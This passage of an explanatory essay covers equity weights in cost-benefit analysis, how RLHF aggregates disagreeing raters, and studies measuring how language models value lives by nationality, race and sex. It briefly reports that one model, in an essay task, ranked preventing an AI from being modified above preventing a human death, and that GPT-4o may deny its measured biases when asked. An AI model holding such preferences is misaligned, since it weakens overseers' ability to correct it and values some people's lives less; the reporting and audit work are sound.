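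Supporters of the weights make the same point. In a public comment, the Economic Policy Institute said much cost-benefit analysis has a "clear empirical flaw" because it fails to account for money being worth less to people as they get richer. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2023), a research organisation that later published Acland's report, also supported giving agencies the option to use the weights.

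The term "empirical flaw" is slightly too strong. Evidence can show that money matters less to people as they get richer, but not that a government should maximise total well-being. Viscusi can fairly call that a choice of social welfare function on which there is no consensus.

Viscusi would rather have agencies report who gains and who loses, using standard income categories, and let politicians weigh the gains against the losses. In *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, another reviewer, Blomquist, likewise wanted the main estimate to use conventional market values, with effects on particular groups shown alongside it.

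But officials can overlook effects reported outside the main total. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth gives an example from 2019, when the government proposed to restrict eligibility for food assistance. The analysis recorded billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government, so the main comparison of costs and benefits left out the loss to those households.

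Separate reporting is even less useful for driving software, which acts only on the penalties it has. If a company's managers want income to count, they have to build it into those penalties beforehand.

Using weights can also lead to approving very wasteful ways of helping people. At ε = 1.4, a safety feature worth $30 to a lower-income user passes the test even if it costs higher-income users $209, because higher-income users' dollars count for about a seventh as much. Both groups would be better off if the higher-income users gave the lower-income user $100 in cash instead. Economists who make this argument usually conclude that governments should redistribute through taxes and benefits and leave weights out of regulation.

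The argument is strongest when someone could make the cash transfer, as a legislature can but a safety regulator mostly can't. The waste is real even when no one can make the transfer, so a company that used weights would do well to check the unweighted total before spending $209 of one customer's money on safety worth $30 to another.

### Weights in practice

In Acland's results, equity weights do not always favour strict regulation, even though they give more weight to benefits for the poor and less to costs for the rich.

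Acland used records of household purchases to estimate who would benefit from a proposed FDA rule on cosmetics that contain talc, and who would pay higher prices. The average weight was 1.4 on consumers' benefits and 1.96 on their costs, so the people who paid most were poorer than the people who gained most, even though all of them bought the same kind of product. In Acland's illustration, a rule with $10 million of benefits and $9 million of costs would pass without weights but fail with them, because the weighted benefits would be $14 million and the weighted costs $17.6 million.

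The overall weight on companies' costs was also surprising, at about 1. Household shareholders are rich on average and had a weight of 0.45, but charities and other non-profits hold almost 40% of US shares. Acland assumed that non-profits' spending benefits the whole population evenly, which gave their share of the cost a weight of 2.04 and raised the overall weight. If non-profits such as universities and museums mainly serve richer people, the overall weight should be much lower.

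Equity weighting made little difference for a proposed rule to protect workers from heat, raising the ratio of benefits to costs from 1.18 to 1.29. Workers in hot jobs were not especially poor, and consumers would bear some of the cost.

Acland had also expected a high weight for teachers in Head Start, a preschool programme for low-income families, because their pay is low. But the weight was 0.71, because many of the teachers live with someone who earns much more. A company that guessed its users' incomes from their occupations could make the same mistake.

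Even accurate income data can give the wrong weight if it comes in broad bands. Suppose users' incomes are spread evenly between $20,000 and $50,000, the reference income is $60,000, and ε is 1.4. The weight at the midpoint is 2.13, but the average weight across the band is 2.38, because weights rise faster below the midpoint than they fall above it. Acland also adjusts income for taxes, benefits and household size. Ignoring taxes and benefits makes poor households look poorer than they are, which gives them too much weight.

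### British practice

The UK government still applies equity weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance on judging public spending and regulation, uses the same formula with an elasticity of 1.3. It compares a group's median income with the national median, after adjusting both for household size. At that elasticity, the weights in the driving example would be 2.46 and 0.41.

Civil servants don't have to weight every proposal. When the effects on different groups are small, they can describe those effects in words. When redistribution is an aim or the effects are very large, they should estimate how the proposal changes each group's welfare. Whenever they use weights, they must show the unweighted figures too, as OMB also required.

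The Treasury applies its formula to changes in a group's income. For deaths, it uses a single average value from representative samples of the population. British practice is therefore close to the final Circular A-4, with weights for money and a uniform value for lives.

The Treasury isn't consistent about the elasticity, however. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses a value of 1.0 to calculate how much less a pound is worth to future people, who will probably be richer. It is hard to see why a pound should lose value faster between a poor person and a rich one today than between a poorer generation and a richer one. The guidance lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, so either figure is defensible on its own.

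### Harms with no price

Equity weights multiply amounts of money, so they don't affect a harm that has no dollar value. If a car's software has no penalty for noise, weighting won't make the car quieter in a poor neighbourhood.

When a benefit has no price, the Treasury suggests calculating how much it would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, then asking whether that value is likely. Suppose a quieter night-time setting costs drivers $5,000 a year and spares 100 residents the noise. It breaks even if each resident values the quiet at $50 a year. If the drivers earn $120,000 and the residents $30,000, weighting at ε = 1.4 lowers the break-even value to about $7, which makes the decision easier without anyone having to settle on a price.

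Another approach measures well-being directly. British officials can use the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. If noise lowers the satisfaction of 100 residents by 0.1 points for a year, the harm is 10 WELLBYs whether the residents are rich or poor, so the figure needs no correction for income. Equity weights become relevant only when someone compares the harm with a monetary cost.

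The same goes for the judgments that train a reward model, since raters don't pay to avoid the harms they score. A developer who multiplied poorer raters' scores by an equity weight would be correcting for a distortion those scores don't have. The developer might still take the prioritarian view that harm to badly-off people matters more, but that view calls for a higher weight on harm to poorer *users*, whoever did the rating.

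### Gaps that don't come from income

An equity weight depends only on income, so it doesn't correct differences in valuation that have other causes. For example, a White worker and a Black worker might both earn $60,000 but have estimated VSLs of $6 million and $3.6 million because employers offer the Black worker less extra pay for dangerous work. Both have a weight of 1, so the $2.4 million gap remains after weighting. Weighting would even make the lower figure look fair, since the analyst could truthfully report having adjusted for inequality.

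Equity weights can leave gaps between men and women for a similar reason. A husband and wife who share an income have the same weight, even if their separate wages imply different values for their safety.

Annual income can be a misleading measure of how well off young and old people are. A medical student may have almost no income but excellent prospects, and a retired person may have a small pension but a valuable house. The formula treats both as poor. The student's higher weight happens to offset the way limited borrowing lowers young people's VSLs, but the formula assigns it because the student's current income is low, not to correct for borrowing limits. A 20-year-old with the same income but without those prospects gets the same weight.

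According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines*, OMB's draft encouraged agencies to consider inequality by race, age and geography as well as income and wealth. However, its weighting formula used only income. A company could choose income weights because they also narrow a racial gap, though this raises a separate legal question. Even then, the weights would not account for the part of the gap that exists between people with the same income.

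A uniform value handles the discriminatory wage offers better than equity weights do. If a company values the lives of both workers, who each earn $60,000, at $6 million each, the effect of those offers disappears, and the company doesn't need to know either worker's race or income. It can then use equity weights where they work well, to give more weight to the $60 that a cautious setting costs a driver who can't easily spare it.

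## What happens when a model learns from groups that disagree?

An equity weight multiplies an explicit figure, but a reward model's exchange rates between harms are only implicit in its scores. When groups of raters disagree in the training data, the training method determines how much each group's judgments count.

### From judgments to scores

A rater reads two responses to the same request, X and Y, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, a method from the 1950s for ranking things by comparing them in pairs, converts the gap between the scores into a probability:

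chance of picking X = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Engineers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

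The formula can also be used to work out the gap from raters' choices. If raters pick X with probability p, the gap that fits is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), known as the log-odds. If they pick X three times in four, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

A single gap can match only one rate. If two groups pick X at different rates, a reward model trained on everyone's judgments, without information about who made them, fits the rate in the combined data. A developer who trains one model this way has therefore chosen how to combine the groups' views, just as an agency does when it averages estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL).

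### A minority that almost always says no

Suppose response X contains a joke about an ethnic group, and response Y makes the same point without it. For pairs like this, 70% of raters choose X three times in four, while the other 30% choose Y 99 times in 100.

| Raters | Share of raters | Chance of choosing X | Log-odds for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 75% | 1.10 |
| Minority | 30% | 1% | −4.60 |
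| Everyone, pooled | 100% | 52.8% | 0.11 |

The pooled rate is (0.7 × 75%) + (0.3 × 1%) = 52.8%, so the reward model gives X a slightly higher score. But the weighted average of the two groups' log-odds is (0.7 × 1.10) − (0.3 × 4.60) = −0.61, which favours Y.

The two methods disagree because a percentage can't fall below zero. If the minority had chosen Y only 90 times in 100, the pooled rate would be less than three points higher. The minority's log-odds would be less than half as large, at −2.20, and the average log-odds would favour X too.

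### Does consistency show how much people care?

Choosing X here reduces welfare only if log-odds measure strength of preference on the same scale for everyone. The Bradley-Terry formula makes that easy to assume because it treats a rater who wavers as nearly indifferent.

People also waver for other reasons, such as inattention. Someone who always prefers X but clicks at random half the time will also choose X three times in four. Abdel Haq and colleagues found random answering in their survey, so this is a real possibility. If the majority in the example is inattentive and the minority careful, the average log-odds exaggerate how much more the minority cares.

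A rater who chooses Y every time has infinite log-odds and would outvote everyone else, though the rater might just be applying a simple rule such as "pick the shorter one". A developer would also struggle to tell which option the average favours, because it favours Y only if the minority chooses Y more than about 93% of the time, and distinguishing 90% from 95% would take many repeated judgments.

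Strength of preference isn't the same as harm, either. In the joke example, it seems natural to assume the 30% are the people the joke is about. Suppose instead that they are raters who nearly always pick whichever response insults immigrants, and that Y is the insulting response. The numbers would be the same, so averaging the log-odds would still select Y.

The pooled rate is no better as a measure of harm. To find out how bad a response is, a developer would do better to ask raters about its severity than to infer it from how often they change their minds.

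### Unanimous raters can lose

With more than two responses, Bradley-Terry training is closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each option gets a point for every option a voter ranks below it. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, credit Siththaranjan and others with proving that a standard version of the training ranks responses in the same order as Borda.

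Suppose three raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C, because two raters put A last. If the developer leaves C out, A beats B by three votes to two, so including C changes the winner even though no rater ranks it first.

The Borda count is sensitive to how far down people rank a response, which can be useful when that response is harmful. The same sensitivity makes its scores depend on which alternatives the developer happened to show.

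Linear reward models, which score a response by adding up its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, can fail in a more surprising way. Nasipuri and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Ge and others showing that such a model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. As a made-up example, suppose the only feature is length, and everyone prefers a medium response to a long one and a long one to a short one. The longer response wins two of the three comparisons, so training gives length a positive weight. The model then scores the long response above the medium one, which everyone prefers.

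A richer set of features would fix that case but not the general problem. Nasipuri and colleagues report that later work found the same failures in models that use more complicated (polynomial) functions of the features. The training method is partly responsible, since Ge and others also found a different rule that respects unanimous preferences whenever each rater's own ranking fits the linear form. Nasipuri and colleagues' method reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16% on a set of real judgments, compared with ordinary training.

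These proofs show that the failures can happen, but they don't establish how often. The linear theory also doesn't account for the fact that large reward models usually learn their features during training.

The theory can't settle the joke example either. Researchers also want reward models to give a higher score to the response that a majority prefers, which requires X. Anyone who thinks the minority's stronger objection should win has to give up majority rule, at least in this case.

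### Choosing between effects on people

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start by measuring how a trained model affects each rater's welfare. They assume that each rater attaches a weight to every feature of a response, and they calculate how much more or less of each feature the model delivers than random choice would. A rater's welfare is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature.

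For example, a model might deliver 0.2 more brevity and 0.1 more caution than random choice. A rater with weights of 1 for brevity and 3 for caution would gain 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, while a rater with weights of 1 and −4 would lose 0.2.

A model's internal settings affect welfare in complicated ways, but welfare is a simple sum of the features delivered. A developer can therefore search directly among the achievable combinations of features for the one with the highest average welfare. The developer can also easily add a condition, such as a minimum level of welfare for everyone.

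Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary pooled training has the same effect on everyone's welfare as answering each request by picking a rater at random and copying that person's choice. The proof requires the requests in training to resemble those the model later receives.

In the joke example, copying a random rater's choice would produce X 52.8% of the time. A developer could instead train the model to always give the higher-scoring response. The table applies Wojtowicz and colleagues' measure, which multiplies a group's log-odds by how far the model's rate of giving X is above one half:

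| What the model does | How often it gives X | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies a random rater's choice | 52.8% | 0.03 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Always gives the response with the higher pooled score | 100% | 0.55 | −2.30 | −0.30 |
| Always gives the response with the higher average log-odds | 0% | −0.55 | 2.30 | 0.30 |

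A small preference in the pooled data does little damage if the model reproduces it as a small preference, but about 18 times as much if the developer turns it into a rule.

Pooling limits what people can gain by exaggerating. If the majority started choosing X every time, the pooled rate would rise only to 70.3%, while the majority's own log-odds would become infinite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that raters whose answers vary can still gain by pretending to be more certain than they are, but nobody gains by lying once everyone always picks their favourite.

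Pooling also discards information that a developer may want later. A rate of 52.8% could come from this 70–30 split or from raters who are nearly indifferent. If the data records who made each judgment, a developer can reweight it to reproduce any weighted average of the raters' preferences.

### Kidneys, food and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their approach on four sets of real choices. People chose between two kidney patients, two recipients of donated food, two chatbot responses, or two groups of characters in a trolley problem, where saving one group means sacrificing the other. The researchers estimated each person's weights and calculated how far average welfare would fall if the system followed a randomly chosen person instead of maximising it. Pooled training gets closer to this random rule as raters become more consistent.

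| Choices | Gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost by following a random person | How often the estimated weights predict a person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 66 points | 15.7% | 88% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% | 75% |
| Food recipients | 52 points | 31.0% | 80% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60% |

The loss grows as people split more evenly. In the joke example it would be 140%, because a system that followed a random rater's favourite would leave average welfare below zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit when a small group with strong preferences faces a large group with weak ones, but this pattern did not generally arise in their data. People choosing between kidney patients or between food recipients mostly agreed on which features counted in someone's favour, but disagreed about how much each one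 counted.

The trolley figure is not very reliable. The estimated weights predicted new choices correctly only 60% of the time, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. We can't learn much from them about how strongly anyone feels. The food data are better but come from only 19 people.

A bigger limitation is that these numbers measure the welfare of the survey's respondents. A kidney system with a loss of zero would best satisfy those respondents, and patients' survival would count only as far as the respondents care about it.

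On the chatbot data, Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested limits on how badly the system may serve any one person. Without a limit, all the rules they compared left some of the 2,387 raters worse off than they would have been with a model that chose at random. Adding a limit kept everyone from falling below it but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it further. A few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of that loss.

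Mathematically, a floor gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. These weights depend on how badly the system would serve a person, whereas equity weights depend on the person's income. In the joke example, a floor of zero would force the model to choose at random, since any other rate leaves one group worse off than chance. Groups have more room to compromise across many kinds of request, because each can get its way on what it cares about most.

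### A reward model for each group

Training a separate reward model for each group is another way to stop the groups' preferences from cancelling each other out. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested this with 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, another detailed ones and the third technical ones. The researchers sorted the raters into three clusters by the responses they chose, without using the true groups, and trained a reward model on each cluster's judgments.

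| Group | One model for everyone | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Best served by the single model | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Worst served by the single model | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The percentages show how often the reward model agreed with a rater's choice. Separate models raised agreement for all three groups and narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest from 15.9 to 9.6 points. They also reversed the order, so the group that had had the highest agreement now had the lowest.

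The improvement looks large partly because the single model did worse than chance. All three groups had 20 members, although Gopinadh and colleagues call one the majority and attribute the imbalance to its prevalence. The experiment therefore shows that averaging conflicting tastes can fail, but it does not show that larger groups override smaller ones.

Separate reward models suit preferences about style, because a chatbot can give one user a short answer and another a long one. They don't help when one decision affects everyone. A platform either removes a threatening post or leaves it up, and with three reward models it still has to decide which one to follow. Group-specific values raise the same problem when a rich and a poor passenger share a car.

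### Helping the worst-served group

A developer limited to one model can still try to make it serve every group tolerably well. The strictest approach trains the model to improve the score of the least satisfied group. MaxMin-RLHF does this with a reward model for each group. A gentler approach uses adaptive weights to give more influence to groups the model has served badly so far.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared these approaches in a federated system, where each group keeps its own data and sends only scores to a central server. The groups were countries in an international opinion survey. A small language model predicted how people would answer each question, either as percentages or as a ranking of the options. It scored well for a country if its prediction was close to that country's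 answers, as estimated by a second model trained on the survey.

The adaptive weight for a group depends on *h*, its average score so far:

weight is proportional to e^((1 − h) ÷ 0.1)

If one country's score is 0.8 and another's is 0.7, the second gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

The 2025 paper recommends adaptive weights, but its results give them little support. When the system predicted percentages with the recommended ways of scoring, nearly all the results matched those from plain averaging. This is probably because the system switched to plain averaging whenever its fairness score reached 0.9, and that score was already about 0.97 or higher before this training began. For ranking, the text says adaptive weights achieved the best score for the worst-served country, 0.61, but the paper's table shows that 0.61 is the average across countries. The worst-served country scored 0.45 with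 adaptive weights, slightly below its 0.47 with plain averaging.

The following year's version was a better test. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raised the threshold to 0.99, so that the weights stayed active for most of the training. They used three small models and added a survey of Americans grouped by traits such as religion, income and party. The table gives the ranking results for one of the models, Google's Gemma:

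| Training method | Countries: average | Countries: worst served | US groups: average | US groups: worst served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.461 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.255 |
| Plain average | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.518 | 0.309 |
| Least satisfied group only | 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.312 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.511 | 0.461 | 0.503 | 0.315 |

The paper's headline claim is that adaptive weights improve the worst-served group's score by up to 28%. That figure comes from the countries test, where the score rose from 0.359 with plain averaging to 0.461 with adaptive weights. Plain averaging had left that group worse off than no training, so adaptive weights raised the worst score by only 6% compared with the original model.

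Among the US groups, the choice of method made little difference for the worst-served group. A model that learned only the most common answer to each question did as well, with 0.318.

Focusing on the least satisfied group didn't reliably help it. In the countries test, the worst-served group did better with adaptive weights than with a method that focused only on whichever group was worst off. Srewa and colleagues suggest that learning from one group's score at a time loses useful information from the others. With a different model, Llama, and the US groups, focusing only on the worst-off group gave that group its best result, 0.294 against 0.285, but lowered the average from 0.499 to 0.434.

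### What a fairness score measures

Both of these papers use the same fairness index. For each question, it compares how far the groups' scores spread with how high they are on average:

fairness = 1 ÷ (1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²)

The index is then the average over all questions, and 1 means that every group gets the same score. If two groups score 0.9 and 0.7, the index is 0.985. If both score 0.4, it is 1, though both groups are much worse off. A developer who reported only the index could improve it by serving the better-served group worse. Srewa and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting average and worst scores.

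Even a high score for every group shows only that the model agrees with the raters, not that it protects the people its decisions affect. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 are threats against Roma people. Two groups of raters, neither of them Roma, agree that the filter should delete those 100 posts and keep the rest. The filter keeps all 1,000, which gives the Roma no protection, yet each group agrees with it 90% of the time and the fairness index is 1.

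Nobody in that example disagreed, but when raters do, equalising their satisfaction can make matters worse. If one group is unhappy because the filter deletes insults that its members enjoy, adaptive weights will give that group more influence, and the people it targets will see more insults.

A better test groups errors by who is harmed, for example by measuring the share of threats against each group that the filter misses. Raters' satisfaction is a reasonable measure when raters stand in for users who bear the consequences, as with the length of an answer, but a poor one when the consequences fall on other people, as with a car's braking or a kidney waiting list.

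### Who gets asked

Wojtowicz and colleagues note that pooled training already sets everyone's weight through who enters the pool, whether or not anyone intended it. In the joke example, the reward model switches from X to Y once the minority makes up more than about 34% of the judgments. A developer could pass that threshold by hiring more raters from the minority or by giving its current minority raters more pairs to judge.

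Developers increasingly use AI models to predict what people would say, and pay for real answers only in some cases. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to divide a limited budget for real answers. Their method uses three other AI models to estimate where the predictions are most likely to be wrong, then to select which real answers to pay for based on how much they would improve the data.

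The developer can adjust two priorities. One gives extra weight to a chosen group. The other favours people whose preferences the data currently represent badly. It counts an improvement for more when it goes to someone with a low score, much as prioritarians give more weight to improving the well-being of people who are worse off.

The main tests used fictional people with written profiles and computer-generated preferences. The table shows how accurate the training data were for the African profiles when real answers covered 20% of the comparisons. The chosen group was a random tenth of the profiles.

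| How the budget was spent | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real answers | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| To raise the average | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| With both priorities | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Choosing carefully helped everyone, mostly by finding bad guesses. Favouring the chosen group then raised its accuracy by four points, with little loss for the others. When Ding and colleagues gave that group double weight without also favouring badly represented people, the others lost more, and more than a third of the budget went to a tenth of the population.

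These differences almost vanished once Ding and colleagues trained a language model on the data. In the two regions they checked, changing the priorities moved each of the trained model's accuracy scores by at most 0.13 percentage points. Buying answers by their method instead of at random improved those scores by at least 0.37 points. A company that announces it has consulted more people from a neglected group may therefore have changed its data but barely changed its product, and it has to test how the finished model treats that group to find out.

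The trained model also became better at predicting the preferences of fictional people who had supplied no answers, so people outside the pool can benefit if they resemble those inside it. A young child crossing the road would benefit less, because no developer collects young children's judgments and the adult raters may not share the child's interests.

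## Do language models already value people differently by group?

Training on people's judgments gives a language model exchange rates that no developer wrote down, including rates between people. Researchers have to infer these rates from the model's choices. They find that changing only a person's group often changes the model's choice, but the size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on the question.

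### Tests from 2026

In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much compensation would be appropriate for a user whose appointment runs 60 minutes late, changing only the user's country. Across 193 countries, the models consistently recommended the highest compensation for users in Europe and usually the lowest for users in Africa.

People in richer countries tend to put a higher price on an hour, so these answers look like rough group-specific values. But relative to GDP per person, adjusted for local prices, the models undervalued the time of users in Asia and South America. A low value also only hurts the user here, because someone else pays. An assistant that claimed refunds at these rates would probably request a smaller refund for a user in Nairobi than for one in Paris.

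*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between outcomes such as preventing one death in different parts of the world. The choices came up in different tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate between the two across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

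Sex also affects models' moral judgments, though the effect varies by model. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found that several models' judgments disadvantaged men. It also cites a study of trolley-style dilemmas in which nationality influenced models' choices more than gender or age did.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ranks countries by asking models which of two countries they would rather see gain influence, and which they trust more to be a force for good. A person can distrust a government without valuing its citizens' lives any less, so these rankings aren't evidence about exchange rates between lives.

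### How to calculate an exchange rate

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed the method that Trhlik and colleagues retested. The researchers describe two outcomes to a model, such as saving 600 people in one country from terminal illness or 500 in another, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. The model must answer "A" or "B". Models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers ask in both orders and combine the answers.

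They then give each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. The utility varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ. The researchers choose the values that best fit the model's choices under this formula:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, turns the gap between two averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84%.

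Next, they fit a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people from each group:

utility of saving N people = a × ln N + b

Here *b* is the utility of saving one person, and *a* sets how much the number of people matters. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers in two groups at which the utilities are equal. If *a* is the same for both groups:

people in group 1 equal to one person in group 2 = e^((b₂ − b₁) ÷ a)

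Dividing by *a* makes the exchange rate depend heavily on *a*. Suppose saving one person from group 2 has a utility 0.35 higher than saving one from group 1. If *a* is 0.5, the exchange rate is 2 to 1. If *a* is 0.15, it is about 10 to 1, even though the model's preference for group 2 is the same. A model that barely distinguishes 10 deaths from 1,000 will therefore seem to have extreme exchange rates between groups. A later version of *Utility Engineering* (2025) leaves out groups whose curves fit badly, but an almost flat curve can fit very well.

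### Nationality in GPT-4o

Mazeika and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued 1 Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives. The order of countries, from most to least valued, was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

This is roughly the reverse of both the values in the IPCC's 1995 chapter, which reflected willingness to pay, and the compensation results, in which users in Africa mostly came last. The two tests used different questions and may have used different models, but the contrast is a reason not to ask which groups "AI" favours in general. A model could claim less money for a Nigerian user and still choose the Nigerian when asked whose life to save.

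GPT-4o's choices weren't random. The largest models in the study chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X less than 1% of the time. More capable models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training text. They add that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country's people if asked outright, so an auditor can't rely on a model's description of itself.

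### Race and sex in later models

In late 2025, the writer Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and more groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a White person from terminal illness one-eighth as much as saving a Black person and one-eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 valued people of other races almost equally, but White people only one-twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 showed nearly the same pattern as GPT-5.

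The gaps between men and women were smaller and mostly favoured women. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man about two-thirds as much as a woman, and GPT-5 Mini valued one woman as much as 4.35 men. The racial and sex gaps both run opposite to those in civilian wage studies.

Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across race and sex. Arctotherium believed that xAI made the model this way deliberately, because the result resembles Elon Musk's views, but that is a guess.

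In Arctotherium's results on immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other category and "illegal aliens" less than any except immigration enforcement agents, though both phrases describe the same people. The exchange rates must therefore partly reflect the tone of the label, so they need careful interpretation. The same effect could explain the racial gaps if "white" appears as a racial label mostly in hostile or critical writing in the training data. Repeating the test with names or family origins instead of racial labels would help check this.

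### Stating who dies

A critic reran the GPT-4o experiment with the researchers' code and found that a small change in wording removed most of the gap. The original options listed only who would be saved. The critic added who would die, so the model chose between, for example, saving 600 Christians while 500 Muslims die and saving 500 Muslims while 600 Christians die.

| Value of one life in GPT-4o's choices | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
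|---|---|---|
| Nigerian (Japanese = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American (Japanese = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The rate between Americans and Nigerians fell from nearly 12 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The critic wasn't sure that the remaining gaps were more than noise.

The critic's explanation is that a model may take the original question to be about which news is better. News that an American has survived malaria also suggests that malaria is spreading in the United States, so it could be worse news than a Nigerian's survival, even to someone who values both lives equally.

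The original study's lead author replied that the prompts mention terminal illness, which exists everywhere, and already say that the people would otherwise die. That answers the malaria example well. But if the original wording made the deaths clear, it is hard to see why stating them explicitly should cut the rate from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7.

Nigeria, Japan and the United States came in the same order under both wordings, so the evidence that GPT-4o's answers rank nationalities is stronger than the evidence for any particular exchange rate.

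### Letting the model stay neutral

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle option for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, leaving four points, a hierarchy of countries returned. They averaged the ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so its size can't be compared directly with the 10-to-1 figure.

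Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is largely a product of the test. That goes a little too far, because forcing a choice doesn't by itself create a hierarchy. A model with no preference could answer "A" every time, and each country would then win half its comparisons because the researchers ask each question in both orders. The forced answers do show some tilt toward certain countries, though it may be so weak that it disappears when the model has another option.

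Whether such a tilt matters depends on the task. A model advising a charity can usually recommend splitting the money equally. Software with one ambulance to send and two callers has to choose between them, and if the calls are otherwise identical, even a slight tilt could favor the same group every time.

### Reasoning before answering

*Utility Engineering* has models answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Its lead author later reported that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason first, but gave no figures in that reply. This may be the most important objection for systems now in use, since a model making serious decisions about people will probably reason before it answers.

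However, each model's exchange rates still changed with the task when Trhlik and colleagues let it reason for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). And in the life-story study by Abdel Haq and colleagues, GPT-5.4's exchange rate between longevity and income was further from people's when it reasoned first.

### From answers to actions

Most of the work that models do is unlike answering a bare question about two groups. Trhlik and colleagues compared such questions with four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, partly because outcomes such as nuclear war are extreme in any context. The ranking of outcomes involving human lives was less stable. Its correlation between the two settings that differed most averaged 0.71 across the models.

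Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task. Its exchange rates varied by a factor of 3.68 for the median pair of outcomes and at least 76 for one pair in twenty. When it wrote a school essay, preventing one death ranked below preventing an AI from being modified for six of the seven world regions. This was true of two regions when it wrote a video script and of none in the other settings.

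The bare question was itself an unusual setting, and only the Reddit post shifted rankings more. An exchange rate measured with the bare question is weak evidence about what the same model will do inside a product. Reassuring results, such as Grok 4 Fast's even treatment of race and sex, might not hold on a different task either.

Some evidence suggests that measured preferences carry over into behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These choices had no real consequences, so the result shows consistency between two kinds of hypothetical answer.

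*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites research closer to real use, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Unequal exchange rates are therefore a more plausible worry in a model that advises donors than in one that writes code.

### What an auditor would have to measure

An auditor has to test a system on the task it performs, with the instructions it runs on, using pairs of cases that differ only in the person's group. Take software that sends an ambulance when a caller's risk of death is high enough. The auditor writes two versions of each call and raises the stated risk in both until the software sends an ambulance. If that happens at 4% for group A and 5% for group B, then:

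value of a life in B relative to a life in A = 4% ÷ 5% = 0.8

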